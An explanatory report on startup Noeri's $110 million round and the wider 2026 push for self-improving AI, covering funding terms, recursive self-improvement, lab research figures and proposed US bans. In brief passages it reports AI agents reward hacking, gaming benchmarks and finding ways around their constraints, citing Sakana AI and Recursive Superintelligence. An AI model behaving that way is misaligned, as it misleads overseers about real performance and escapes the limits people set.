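# Noeri's $110 million round and the 2026 investments in self-improving AI

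## The November 2026 round and the terms needed to read it

Noeri is an artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto, California, and Zurich. Two Stanford computer science professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded it in 2026 and run it as co-chief executives. It develops what it calls self-improving AI, systems that a company or research group builds from its own data and that keep improving as they work. On 16 November 2026, Noeri introduced itself publicly and announced that it had raised $110 million.

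"Self-improving AI" attracted a lot of money in 2026. Several other startups raised far more than Noeri under the same label, with plans ranging from software that tunes the AI tools a company already uses to AI that carries out research on AI. Noeri's round looks ordinary in structure, so readers can easily learn most of the terms used in the larger deals from it.

Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the investment. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, lists four more venture firms: Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA (New Enterprise Associates). Three operating companies joined them as "strategic investors": Cisco Investments, the investment arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco; the chip designer Nvidia; and Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing business data.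 Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, omits Nvidia and writes "Cisco Ventures". Both look like slips, since Noeri's website, *The plural of intelligence*, shows the logos of all eight investors.

Noeri will use the money for research and development and to expand its technical staff, according to *Noeri Raises $110 Million in Funding Led by Menlo Ventures* (Chaturvedi, 2026). The company is hiring researchers and engineers in both cities.

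### The founders and their team

*Noeri AI* (Kim, 2026) dates the company's founding to May, about six months before the November announcement. A company that young has little to show investors beyond its people and plans, so the founders' records probably counted for more than they would in a later round.

Choi studied at Seoul National University, took a doctorate at Cornell and taught at the University of Washington, then worked as a senior research director at Nvidia before joining Stanford in 2025. Her 2010 doctoral thesis was about getting software to analyse opinions in text. She later worked on commonsense reasoning (getting software to draw the everyday inferences that people make without noticing) and more recently on AI for science. She won a MacArthur Fellowship, known in the press as the "genius grant", in 2022.

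Guestrin is one of the creators of XGBoost, a free and widely used program that makes predictions from tables of data by combining many small decision trees. He co-founded the machine learning company Turi, which Apple bought in 2016, and then led machine learning and AI at Apple. He now directs the Stanford AI Lab and works on ways for models to keep learning after people start using them. He counts Noeri as his seventh startup.

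According to Wheatley, the two had already spent years working on self-improving systems at the University of Washington. Noeri lists seventeen other people on its founding team, mostly from universities. One is Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who has spent more than a decade working on AI systems that act through language.

### What a funding round is

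A startup that needs money before it has earned much usually sells part of itself. In a funding round, the company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors on agreed terms. The cash goes to the company, which spends it on salaries and computing. Earlier shareholders keep their shares, but those shares are now a smaller fraction of the total.

The lead investor negotiates the terms of a round, including the price, with the founders, usually puts in the largest amount, and often takes a seat on the board. The other investors mostly accept those terms or stay out. Reports name Menlo as the lead in Noeri's round, which means that Menlo negotiated the terms and the other seven investors accepted its judgement of the price.

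That price determines the company's valuation, which is what the whole company would be worth if every share were valued at the price paid in the round. For example, a hypothetical startup has 8 million shares, all held by its founders and staff, and wants to raise $110 million. The fraction of the company it gives up depends on what investors will pay for each share.

| | Lower price | Higher price |
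|---|---|---|
| Price of each new share | $55 | $110 |
| New shares sold | 2 million | 1 million |
| Money raised | $110 million | $110 million |
| Shares in existence afterwards | 10 million | 9 million |
| Valuation after the round | $550 million | $990 million |
| Fraction the new investors own | 20% | 11% |

The amount raised is the same in both cases, but the investors in the right-hand column have made a much bolder bet. To get ten times their money back, they need the company to reach a value of $9.9 billion, while the others need $5.5 billion. Both need more than that if later rounds reduce their stakes. The sum raised mostly reflects how much the company wants to spend. The valuation, which is missing for Noeri, reflects the investors' opinion of the company's prospects.

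Reka AI, a real company that develops models for text, images, video and audio, also raised $110 million with backing from Nvidia and Snowflake. It did so in July 2025 at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025). The investors bought 11% of Reka if that valuation includes the new cash ("post-money"), or slightly under 10% if it doesn't ("pre-money"). There is no good reason to infer Noeri's valuation from Reka's, even though the rounds were the same size and shared two backers. Reka was three years old and had several models on offer, while Noeri was about six months old, and neither Nvidia nor Snowflake led Noeri's round.

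A published valuation tends to be too high. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before the founders and staff if the company sells for a low price. This makes preferred shares more valuable than the others, but the headline valuation is the price of a preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares.

### Financial and strategic investors

Menlo, Madrona, Kindred, Wing and NEA are venture capital firms, a type of financial investor. A venture capital firm raises money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, buys shares in young companies, and has to return the money with a profit, typically within about a decade. It makes that profit when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Most startups fail or return little, so the firm depends on a few very large successes.

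Cisco, Nvidia and Snowflake are strategic investors, which are operating companies that invest partly to help their own business, for instance by winning a customer or learning about a technology early. They may also want to profit from the shares. An investor can be called strategic whether it contributes a large part of a round or a token amount.

Headlines can obscure this difference. The subheading of Noeri's press release (2026) names Menlo and Madrona as the company's backers. Dina's headline pairs Menlo with Nvidia instead, which is understandable, since far more readers have heard of Nvidia. But no figure for Nvidia's part is public, and nobody has reported that it supplied a large portion of the $110 million.

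### What Noeri did not disclose

Noeri did not disclose its valuation, Dina notes, citing Bloomberg, which broke the story. The company also did not disclose how much of the $110 million each of the eight investors contributed, or what share of the company they now own together. It has published no revenue figures and named no customers. The lack of named customers matters most for judging the business. Noeri's website says the product "Works in production", meaning in a company's real daily operations, but does not identify a company using it that way. Noeri may have paying customers who prefer to stay anonymous, or it may equally have only prospective ones.

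Startups often keep their valuations private, so little can be inferred from Noeri's decision to do so. Tong and Paul reported in *‘AI godmother’ Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* that World Labs, which Li, another Stanford professor, launched in 2024 with $230 million, also declined to share its valuation. The investors were similar too. Venture firms including NEA led the round, and the investment arms of the chip companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia took part.

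Little more information became public in the weeks after the launch. Chaturvedi's article, as updated on 30 November, still gives no valuation or revenue and names no customer. Official filings could supply some of the missing details. An American company that sells shares privately normally files a short notice, called Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The form shows how much the company has sold and to how many investors, but it gives no valuation and lets the company decline to state its revenue. The corporate charter can reveal more. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, it usually states the number of authorised shares and the original price of each class of preferred stock, which analysts use to estimate a valuation.

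Nearly all the public information about Noeri comes from the company. Its announcement is the source for the amount, the list of investors and the description of the product, and interviews added the founders' account of how the idea arose. The claim that a small model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on the projects of a Stanford microbiology and immunology team also comes from the company. Wheatley and Dina both attribute it to Choi, speaking to Bloomberg. Reporters independently added only that the company would not give a valuation and, in Kim's case, the month of its founding.

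The founders' careers are easier to check, because other institutions keep records of them. Stanford University's faculty profile, *Yejin Choi*, confirms Choi's chair and MacArthur Fellowship. Noeri's site credits her with two appearances on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI, and a biography from the machine learning podcast TWIML AI, also titled *Yejin Choi*, gives the years as 2023 and 2025. The three sources differ slightly on how many best-paper and test-of-time awards she has won, with ten in the Stanford profile, twelve in the podcast biography and "more than a dozen" on Noeri's site, probably because some of the profiles are out of date.

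### Models, agents and scaffolds

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well on many examples. In most products, the parameters then stay the same until the developer releases a new version. This is what Noeri means when it complains that most models stop learning once their training ends.

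An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so other people can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. If a model is closed, or proprietary, the developer keeps the parameters private and customers pay to send requests to the model. Noeri's system works with both kinds.

An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Reuters' *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup* (2025) describes agents more briefly as "systems that use AI to perform actions on their own". For example, a chatbot might explain how to book a flight, whereas an agent would go to the airline's site and book it.

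The scaffold is everything around a model that shapes its work: the instructions, the tools, the memory and the choice of model for each step. For an insurer's claims agent, the scaffold might consist of instructions on what counts as a complete claim, a tool for looking up policies, a memory of earlier letters from the same customer, and a rule that sends mail sorting to a cheap model and reply drafting to an expensive one. If the agent keeps approving claims for water damage that the policy excludes, the insurer could add a line to the instructions or give the agent a better tool for searching the exclusions, without changing the models. Or it could train one of the models further on past claims that staff had corrected, which would change that model's parameters.

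Rewriting the scaffold is usually quick and easy to undo, and a manager can read the new instruction and see what it does. Retraining can teach a model things that are hard to put into instructions, but nobody can see its effects by reading the altered numbers, so the insurer has to test the retrained model to find out what else has changed. An insurer that rents a closed model can rewrite the scaffold as it likes but can retrain the model only if the developer offers that service, while with an open-weight model it can do both.

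## Three things "self-improving AI" can mean

When the insurer's agent kept approving water-damage claims, people had to notice the mistake and decide how to fix it. In a system sold as self-improving, software does at least part of that work. Companies use the label for three activities, which differ in what changes, what stays fixed and who or what judges the result.

| | Scaffold improvement | Continual learning | Automated AI research |
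|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The instructions, tools, memory or choice of model | The parameters of a model already in use | The design of AI models, or the methods for training them |
| What usually stays fixed | The models' parameters | The model's design and the method of updating it | The goal, the measure of success and the AI that does the research |
| Who usually judges | The company using the agent, with test cases | The people using the model, through their corrections | An automatic score that people have chosen |

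In scaffold improvement, an AI changes the scaffold while the models' parameters stay fixed. At the insurer, a second model could read the wrongly approved claims, find that most involve slow leaks, and add an instruction to check the exclusion for gradual damage. The insurer would then run the agent on a few hundred claims that staff have already settled and keep the instruction if the agent gets more of them right than before.

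In continual learning, a model's parameters keep changing in response to its work after a company has put it into use. Each time a claims handler overrules the agent, software saves the correction, and every night it trains the model further on that day's corrections. Neural networks that train on new material tend to get worse at old material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Staff judge the agent case by case, so they can easily miss this decline. The insurer would also need to retest the model on types of claim that nobody has corrected lately.

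In automated AI research, an AI proposes, runs and judges experiments meant to improve AI models or the way developers train them. The startup Recursive Superintelligence has built a system that proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it, learns from the result and decides what to try next, according to Sina's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026). People still set the target and choose how to score the results. The company added checks for reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

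Those checks are necessary because the AI can run thousands of experiments, and some will do well by exploiting a flaw in the test. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Tokyo research lab Sakana AI, lists failures the lab has seen in its own systems, including changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment and agents that found ways around their constraints.

### When improvement is recursive

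Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is automated AI research whose results make the next round of that research more effective. Suppose an AI finds a way to train models in 3% less time. The process is recursive if the developer uses the discovery to build a better AI researcher, which then finds more or larger improvements. It is not recursive if the developer only uses the discovery to make a cheaper chatbot, because that doesn't improve the next round of research. Scaffold improvement and continual learning are likewise recursive when the result of one round makes the next round of improvement more effective.

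The idea is older than today's models. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines and could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. Practical systems try a change and measure the result instead of proving beforehand that it will help.

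AI companies disagree on what counts as self-improving AI. Some include any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). The looser definition covers a programmer at an AI lab who uses a chatbot to fix a bug. The stricter one excludes a lab where AI makes each round of research faster but people still choose the experiments, even though progress there could accelerate greatly. A definition based on whether each round of improvement helps the next avoids both problems.

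Suppose three systems each go through ten rounds of improvement. The first starts with an ability of 100 and gains 10 every round. The second also starts at 100 but gains 10% of its current ability each round, so its gains keep growing. The third starts out getting 60% of its tasks right, can never do better than 90%, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 90% each round.

| Rounds completed | Fixed gain of 10 | Compounding gain of 10% | A fifth of the gap to 90% |
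|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 66% |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 80% |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 87% |

All three systems improve, but only the compounding one passes the test. After one round it looks the same as the system with a fixed gain, so a company can't demonstrate recursion with a single before-and-after comparison. The system with a ceiling gains 6 percentage points in its first round and only 0.8 in its tenth. Scaffold improvement often follows this pattern, because better instructions help an agent use abilities its model already has, and eventually the agent is using most of them.

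One formula covers a wide range of cases:

gain per round = k·A^φ

A is the system's present ability to improve AI. The number k stands for everything else that affects the gain, such as the number of chips and human researchers. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly present ability affects the next gain.

- If φ = 0, then A^φ is always 1 and the gain is k every round, however able the system becomes. With k = 10, this is the system that goes from 100 to 200.
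- If φ = 1, the gain is proportional to ability. With k = 0.1, this is the system that goes from 100 to 259.
- If φ is above 1, even the percentage gain rises. With φ = 2 and k = 0.001, the first round still adds 10, but the tenth adds 184 and takes the system to about 613.

A system with φ between 0 and 1 also passes the test, since each gain is larger than the last, but its percentage growth slows down. If φ = 0.5 and the first gain is again 10, ability reaches about 222 after ten rounds. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen and still fall well short of an explosion. Values above 1 lead to extreme results. If improvement is continuous instead of coming in rounds, the example with φ = 2 reaches infinite ability at the time of the tenth round. No real system can have infinite ability, so something must eventually bring φ down.

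One likely cause is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so a better researcher may need all of its extra ability just to maintain the old rate of progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows that pattern, φ could be close to 0 or even negative.

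Scarce computing power has a similar effect. If a lab's chips can run only 50 experiments a week and an AI proposes 500 good ones, the lab benefits only from being able to run the best 50. Sina's article describes people as the bottleneck in traditional AI research, because few can design the training of a leading model. But *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicts that computing power would largely set the pace once AI could do the research alone.

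Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 80% of a 100-day project ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the remaining work still takes 20, so the project is only 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only five times faster. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

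A rising curve can also be misleading, because the cause may be a rising k. Suppose φ = 0, so the AI's ability has no effect on its progress, but the lab buys enough chips to raise k by 10% each round. Ability then goes from 100 to 259 in ten rounds, exactly as it does with true compounding. Leading labs have greatly increased their spending on computing, so anyone looking for recursion has to separate the progress due to AI from the progress due to that spending.

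### Three hard cases

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of British Columbia in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Sakana AI reports that the agent more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so this is scaffold improvement, although the company lists it under research on recursive self-improvement.

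It could still pass the test, because the agent makes the changes to itself. A higher score isn't enough to pass, since an agent might get better at fixing other people's bugs without getting better at improving itself. Researchers can find out by running the process twice, once with each new version making the next changes and once with the original version making all of them. If the agent improves more in the first run, its improvements are helping to produce further improvements. The fixed model would still limit how much the agent could improve. In Sakana AI's own plan, recursive self-improvement is a later phase, when agents write and test the code of the models they run on.

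Retraining small models on a customer's work is continual learning if it continues while the customer uses the product, and ordinary training if engineers do it only once. Neither is normally recursive. A model that has learned to spot water damage that a policy excludes is better at handling claims, but this doesn't make the next night's training work any better. A good product may attract more customers and so more data, which raises k. To pass the test, the model would have to get better at something that improves its own training, such as choosing which claims to learn from.

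The startup Ricursive Intelligence aims to build AI that designs chips for AI. This doesn't fit any of the three definitions, because it doesn't change an AI's scaffold, parameters or training method. It can still lead to recursive improvement if better chips allow developers to train a better AI, which then designs better chips. Each round would be slow, because a factory has to make the chips and a data centre has to install them before anyone can train the next model.

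### What the large labs say about their own progress

Anthropic uses the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In its essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that Anthropic has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. But they think it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and they give internal company figures.

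By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main software, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better or more useful code. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

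Anthropic's experiments are more informative because they test parts of AI research directly. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test suits AI well because it has a clear goal and an automatic score. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

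Another experiment gave Claude agents more freedom. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

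Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestion of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, 51% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could often improve on a bad decision but rarely on a good one, which is weak evidence that they could direct research themselves.

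Favaro and Clark reply that this may not matter much. They argue that big new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. They think the most likely future is one where AI does most of the development while people still set its direction. That would not meet their own strict definition of recursive self-improvement, but it could easily pass the test of whether each round helps the next.

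The essay also reports that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That looks like φ above 1, though growing budgets could also explain it. The three Claude models that Anthropic gives as examples don't show the acceleration. Their task length rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year (22-fold), then to 12 hours in the second (8-fold). A trend based on many more models could still be right.

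Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Unlike a rising curve, such an estimate is meant to separate the AI's contribution from other causes. It suggests that φ is above 0 at Anthropic, at least for well-specified tasks, but it doesn't show whether φ is above 1.

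Fortune reports that by September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. That month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined work. It later published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) called that day "RSI day", for recursive self-improvement, and noted that OpenAI had used the abbreviation without explaining it.

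Outside researchers disagree about how new this is. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that for years people have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He said attempts to have AI train better AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also argues that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If he is right, better continual learning could make automated AI research more effective, and φ would depend partly on progress in both.

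The labs have also warned about this process. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, and Anthropic planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, and expects that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

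### Which activities the proposed US bans would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules.

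The bill's most important provision for self-improving AI is a ban on "superintelligence precursor" traits. The bill lists six, and Reason explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The ban on funding would make investors liable as well as the companies they back. One listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) paraphrases it, is a system's ability to modify its own functions.

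Automated AI research clearly falls under the ban, whether or not it is recursive. The wording is less clear about how much research an AI must automate, or what counts as "greatly" accelerating it. The ban depends on what a system can do, not on how anyone uses it, so a hospital that uses a general model to summarise patients' records could possess a banned system if the model can also do AI research.

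Scaffold improvement might count as a system modifying its own functions. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be hard to exclude, since it rewrites its own code. The insurer's agent is a less clear case, because a separate model changes its instructions. Lawyers could argue about whether the two models form one system and whether an instruction is a function.

Continual learning is the least certain of the three. Training changes what a model does, but a company's training software makes the change, and the model may have no control over it. Read broadly, the bill could cover a spam filter that retrains every night. A court might avoid that result by using the bill's general definition, which describes a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence.

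The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) appears once in the bill, without a definition. Casar has also proposed a narrower bill specifically on RSI. He posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November, and in a podcast interview released on 11 November he called for a "skinny bill" that would restrict RSI until people have better control of the situation. He considers it a priority for the next Congress and thinks some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill. If RSI means AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, a skinny bill would cover recursive forms of automated AI research but not most scaffold improvement or continual learning. If Congress used the list of precursor traits instead, the bill would be much broader.

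Supporters argue that the companies' own statements justify a ban. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. Casar objects to letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry is allowed to do. He stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

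Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that a ban would sacrifice advances in medicine, science and productivity, along with lower costs for families. Reason objects to outlawing systems for what they could do instead of harm they have done. It points out that the sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. That makes the bill a far larger intervention than a ban on a future superintelligence, though supporters may see the same fact as a reason to act quickly.

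Others share the sponsors' worries but disagree with their remedy. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Some opponents also told Casar that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on one.

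Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cites a "civilizational extinction risk" as his reason for a separate plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a ban on "self-improving AI" until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a temporary ban on "recursive AI". The choice between those terms could decide whether a business like Noeri's is legal. Noeri calls its product self-improving, but a system can get better at a customer's work without getting better at improving AI.

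## How Noeri's system improves an AI at work

Noeri's system starts with an agent that already does a job at a company, or one that the company sets out to build with Noeri. The system analyzes the company's data and workflows, looks for ways to make the agent better or cheaper, and proposes changes. Noeri's home page describes this as a loop in which the agent works in production, learns from outcomes, upgrades its tools and models, and finds further improvements. The page doesn't mention human review, but Dina says that every change comes with an explanation and that a person approves it. He compares this to code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product.

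At the insurer, one turn of the loop might go like this:

1. The agent handles claims as usual, and the system records which files it looked up, which model it used, what it wrote and how much that cost.
2. The system collects the outcomes. A claims handler rewrites a letter, a customer wins an appeal, or nobody complains.
3. The system looks for patterns in the failures and proposes a change.
4. A manager reads the explanation and approves or rejects the change.
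5. The system measures quality and cost on the claims that follow, and the loop starts again.

Noeri promises to take these measurements on the customer's own traffic and metrics. That makes sense, because a model can score highest on a public benchmark and still misread the exclusions in this insurer's policies.

The third step is where the activities sold as self-improvement come apart. Noeri's system can change four things:

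| What changes | Example at the insurer | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Check the exclusion for gradual damage | Scaffold improvement |
| Tools | Write a program that finds the date of damage in repair invoices | Scaffold improvement |
| Choice of model | Send simple windscreen claims to a cheap model | Scaffold improvement |
| The models themselves | Train a small model on claims that staff have corrected | Continual learning, if the training goes on while the agent is in use |

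The other steps don't alter the agent and are needed for both activities. According to Dina, the system changes the models themselves only where doing so is worthwhile, so some customers may get only scaffold improvement.

Improving how a system chooses between models can be either scaffold improvement or continual learning. If a written rule sends windscreen claims to the cheap model, changing that rule is scaffold improvement. If a company instead trains a small model to make the choice and keeps updating it from daily work, that is continual learning. Several members of Noeri's founding team have published research on training small models to choose between models. This research shows what the team knows how to build, but Noeri's home page lists research topics without naming papers, so the product may work differently.

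### Small models that direct larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, called Orchestrator, trained to direct other AI models, some far larger. The work came from Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, and its authors include Choi and Ximing Lu, who is also on Noeri's founding team. For each question, Orchestrator decides at each turn whether to search the web, run code, or pass part of the problem to a specialised maths or coding model or a general one such as GPT-5. It reads the result and chooses again, for up to 50 turns.

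The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and used reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task several times, software scores the attempts, and the model becomes likelier to repeat whatever scored well. A wrong answer earned nothing. A right answer earned more if it was cheap and fast and used the tools that the user preferred. The training then compared each attempt with the others at the same task:

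advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one question for a user who gives correctness a weight of 1 and low cost a weight of 0.5. The cheapest attempt gets the full score for cost, and the most expensive gets zero.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 cents | 1.5 | +1.35 |
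| B | Right | 25 cents | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| C | Wrong | 5 cents | 0 | −0.96 |
| D | Wrong | 15 cents | 0 | −0.96 |

Training makes the model much more likely to repeat its choices in attempt A and somewhat more likely to repeat those in B. Attempt C was as cheap as A but earned no credit for that because its answer was wrong. Without this rule, the model could raise its score by giving quick, cheap, wrong answers.

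Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields), FRAMES (factual questions that require reasoning) and τ²-Bench (tasks that an agent completes by calling software functions). The scores are percentages, and the cost is an average over the first two tests.

| Model in charge | What it could use | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
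|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

The last two rows give the cleanest measure of the training because they show the same small model, with the same tools, before and after it. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Before training, Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, regardless of cost. GPT-5 delegated most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which explains why GPT-5 did worse when it had more models to choose from.

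Orchestrator's saving over GPT-5 is more convincing than its small lead in accuracy. GPT-5 was one of Orchestrator's tools, and Orchestrator called it in about 40% of the steps on τ²-Bench, so the comparison is between GPT-5 alone and a system that partly relies on GPT-5. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator's, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce it and got 77.7.

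The available models change every few months, so a business would also want to know how well Orchestrator works with new ones. Su and colleagues swapped in models that Orchestrator had not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1 to 22.0, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still beat every other model given the same replacements, including GPT-5, which scored 16.4 at 81.3 cents. Part of the fall must come from the replacements, since Orchestrator could no longer call GPT-5. Its ability to choose between models seems to carry over to new ones, although a customer would probably want to retrain it when better models come out.

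### How much comes from the scaffold and how much from training

A second project helps distinguish scaffold improvement from training. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system built mostly at Stanford. Choi is again an author, along with Pan Lu of Noeri's founding team. AgentFlow divides a task among four modules. A planner picks the next step and a tool, an executor uses the tool, a verifier checks the result and decides whether the system has enough information to stop, and a generator writes the answer. All four run on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the researchers trained only the planner.

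A planner is hard to train because a bad decision early on may not cause trouble until several steps later. Li and colleagues simply ran the whole system, checked whether the final answer was right, and gave every decision along the way the same score. This can reward a foolish step in a single run that happens to end in a right answer, but over many runs the useful steps turn up more often in the successes.

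They tested the model on its own, inside the AgentFlow scaffold, and inside the scaffold with a trained planner. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Type of task | Model alone | With the scaffold | With the scaffold and a trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts (four tests) | 15.5 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| General assistant tasks (one test) | 3.2 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 29.1 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
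| Science and medicine (two tests) | 50.0 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

The scaffold accounted for about three quarters of the total gain in fact-finding, presumably because a model that can't look things up does poorly at it. In mathematics, the scaffold added almost nothing until the planner had learned to use it. A company whose agent mainly needs access to the right records may therefore get most of the benefit from improving the scaffold alone. However, people designed this scaffold, so the table doesn't show how well an AI could improve one.

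The trained planner also learned to choose tools that suited the subject. On medical exam questions, general Google searches fell from 66% of its tool calls to 11%, and it mostly used Wikipedia instead. Similarly, an insurer would hope its agent learns that the repair invoice usually has the answer when the customer's letter doesn't.

Neither project is continual learning, because in both the researchers trained a model once and then tested it with its parameters fixed. Noeri would have to keep training its agent on a customer's work for as long as the customer uses it. That is hard in practice because both methods compare several attempts at the same task, and an insurer, for example, can send a claimant only one decision. The extra attempts would have to use old claims with known answers, or a simulation.

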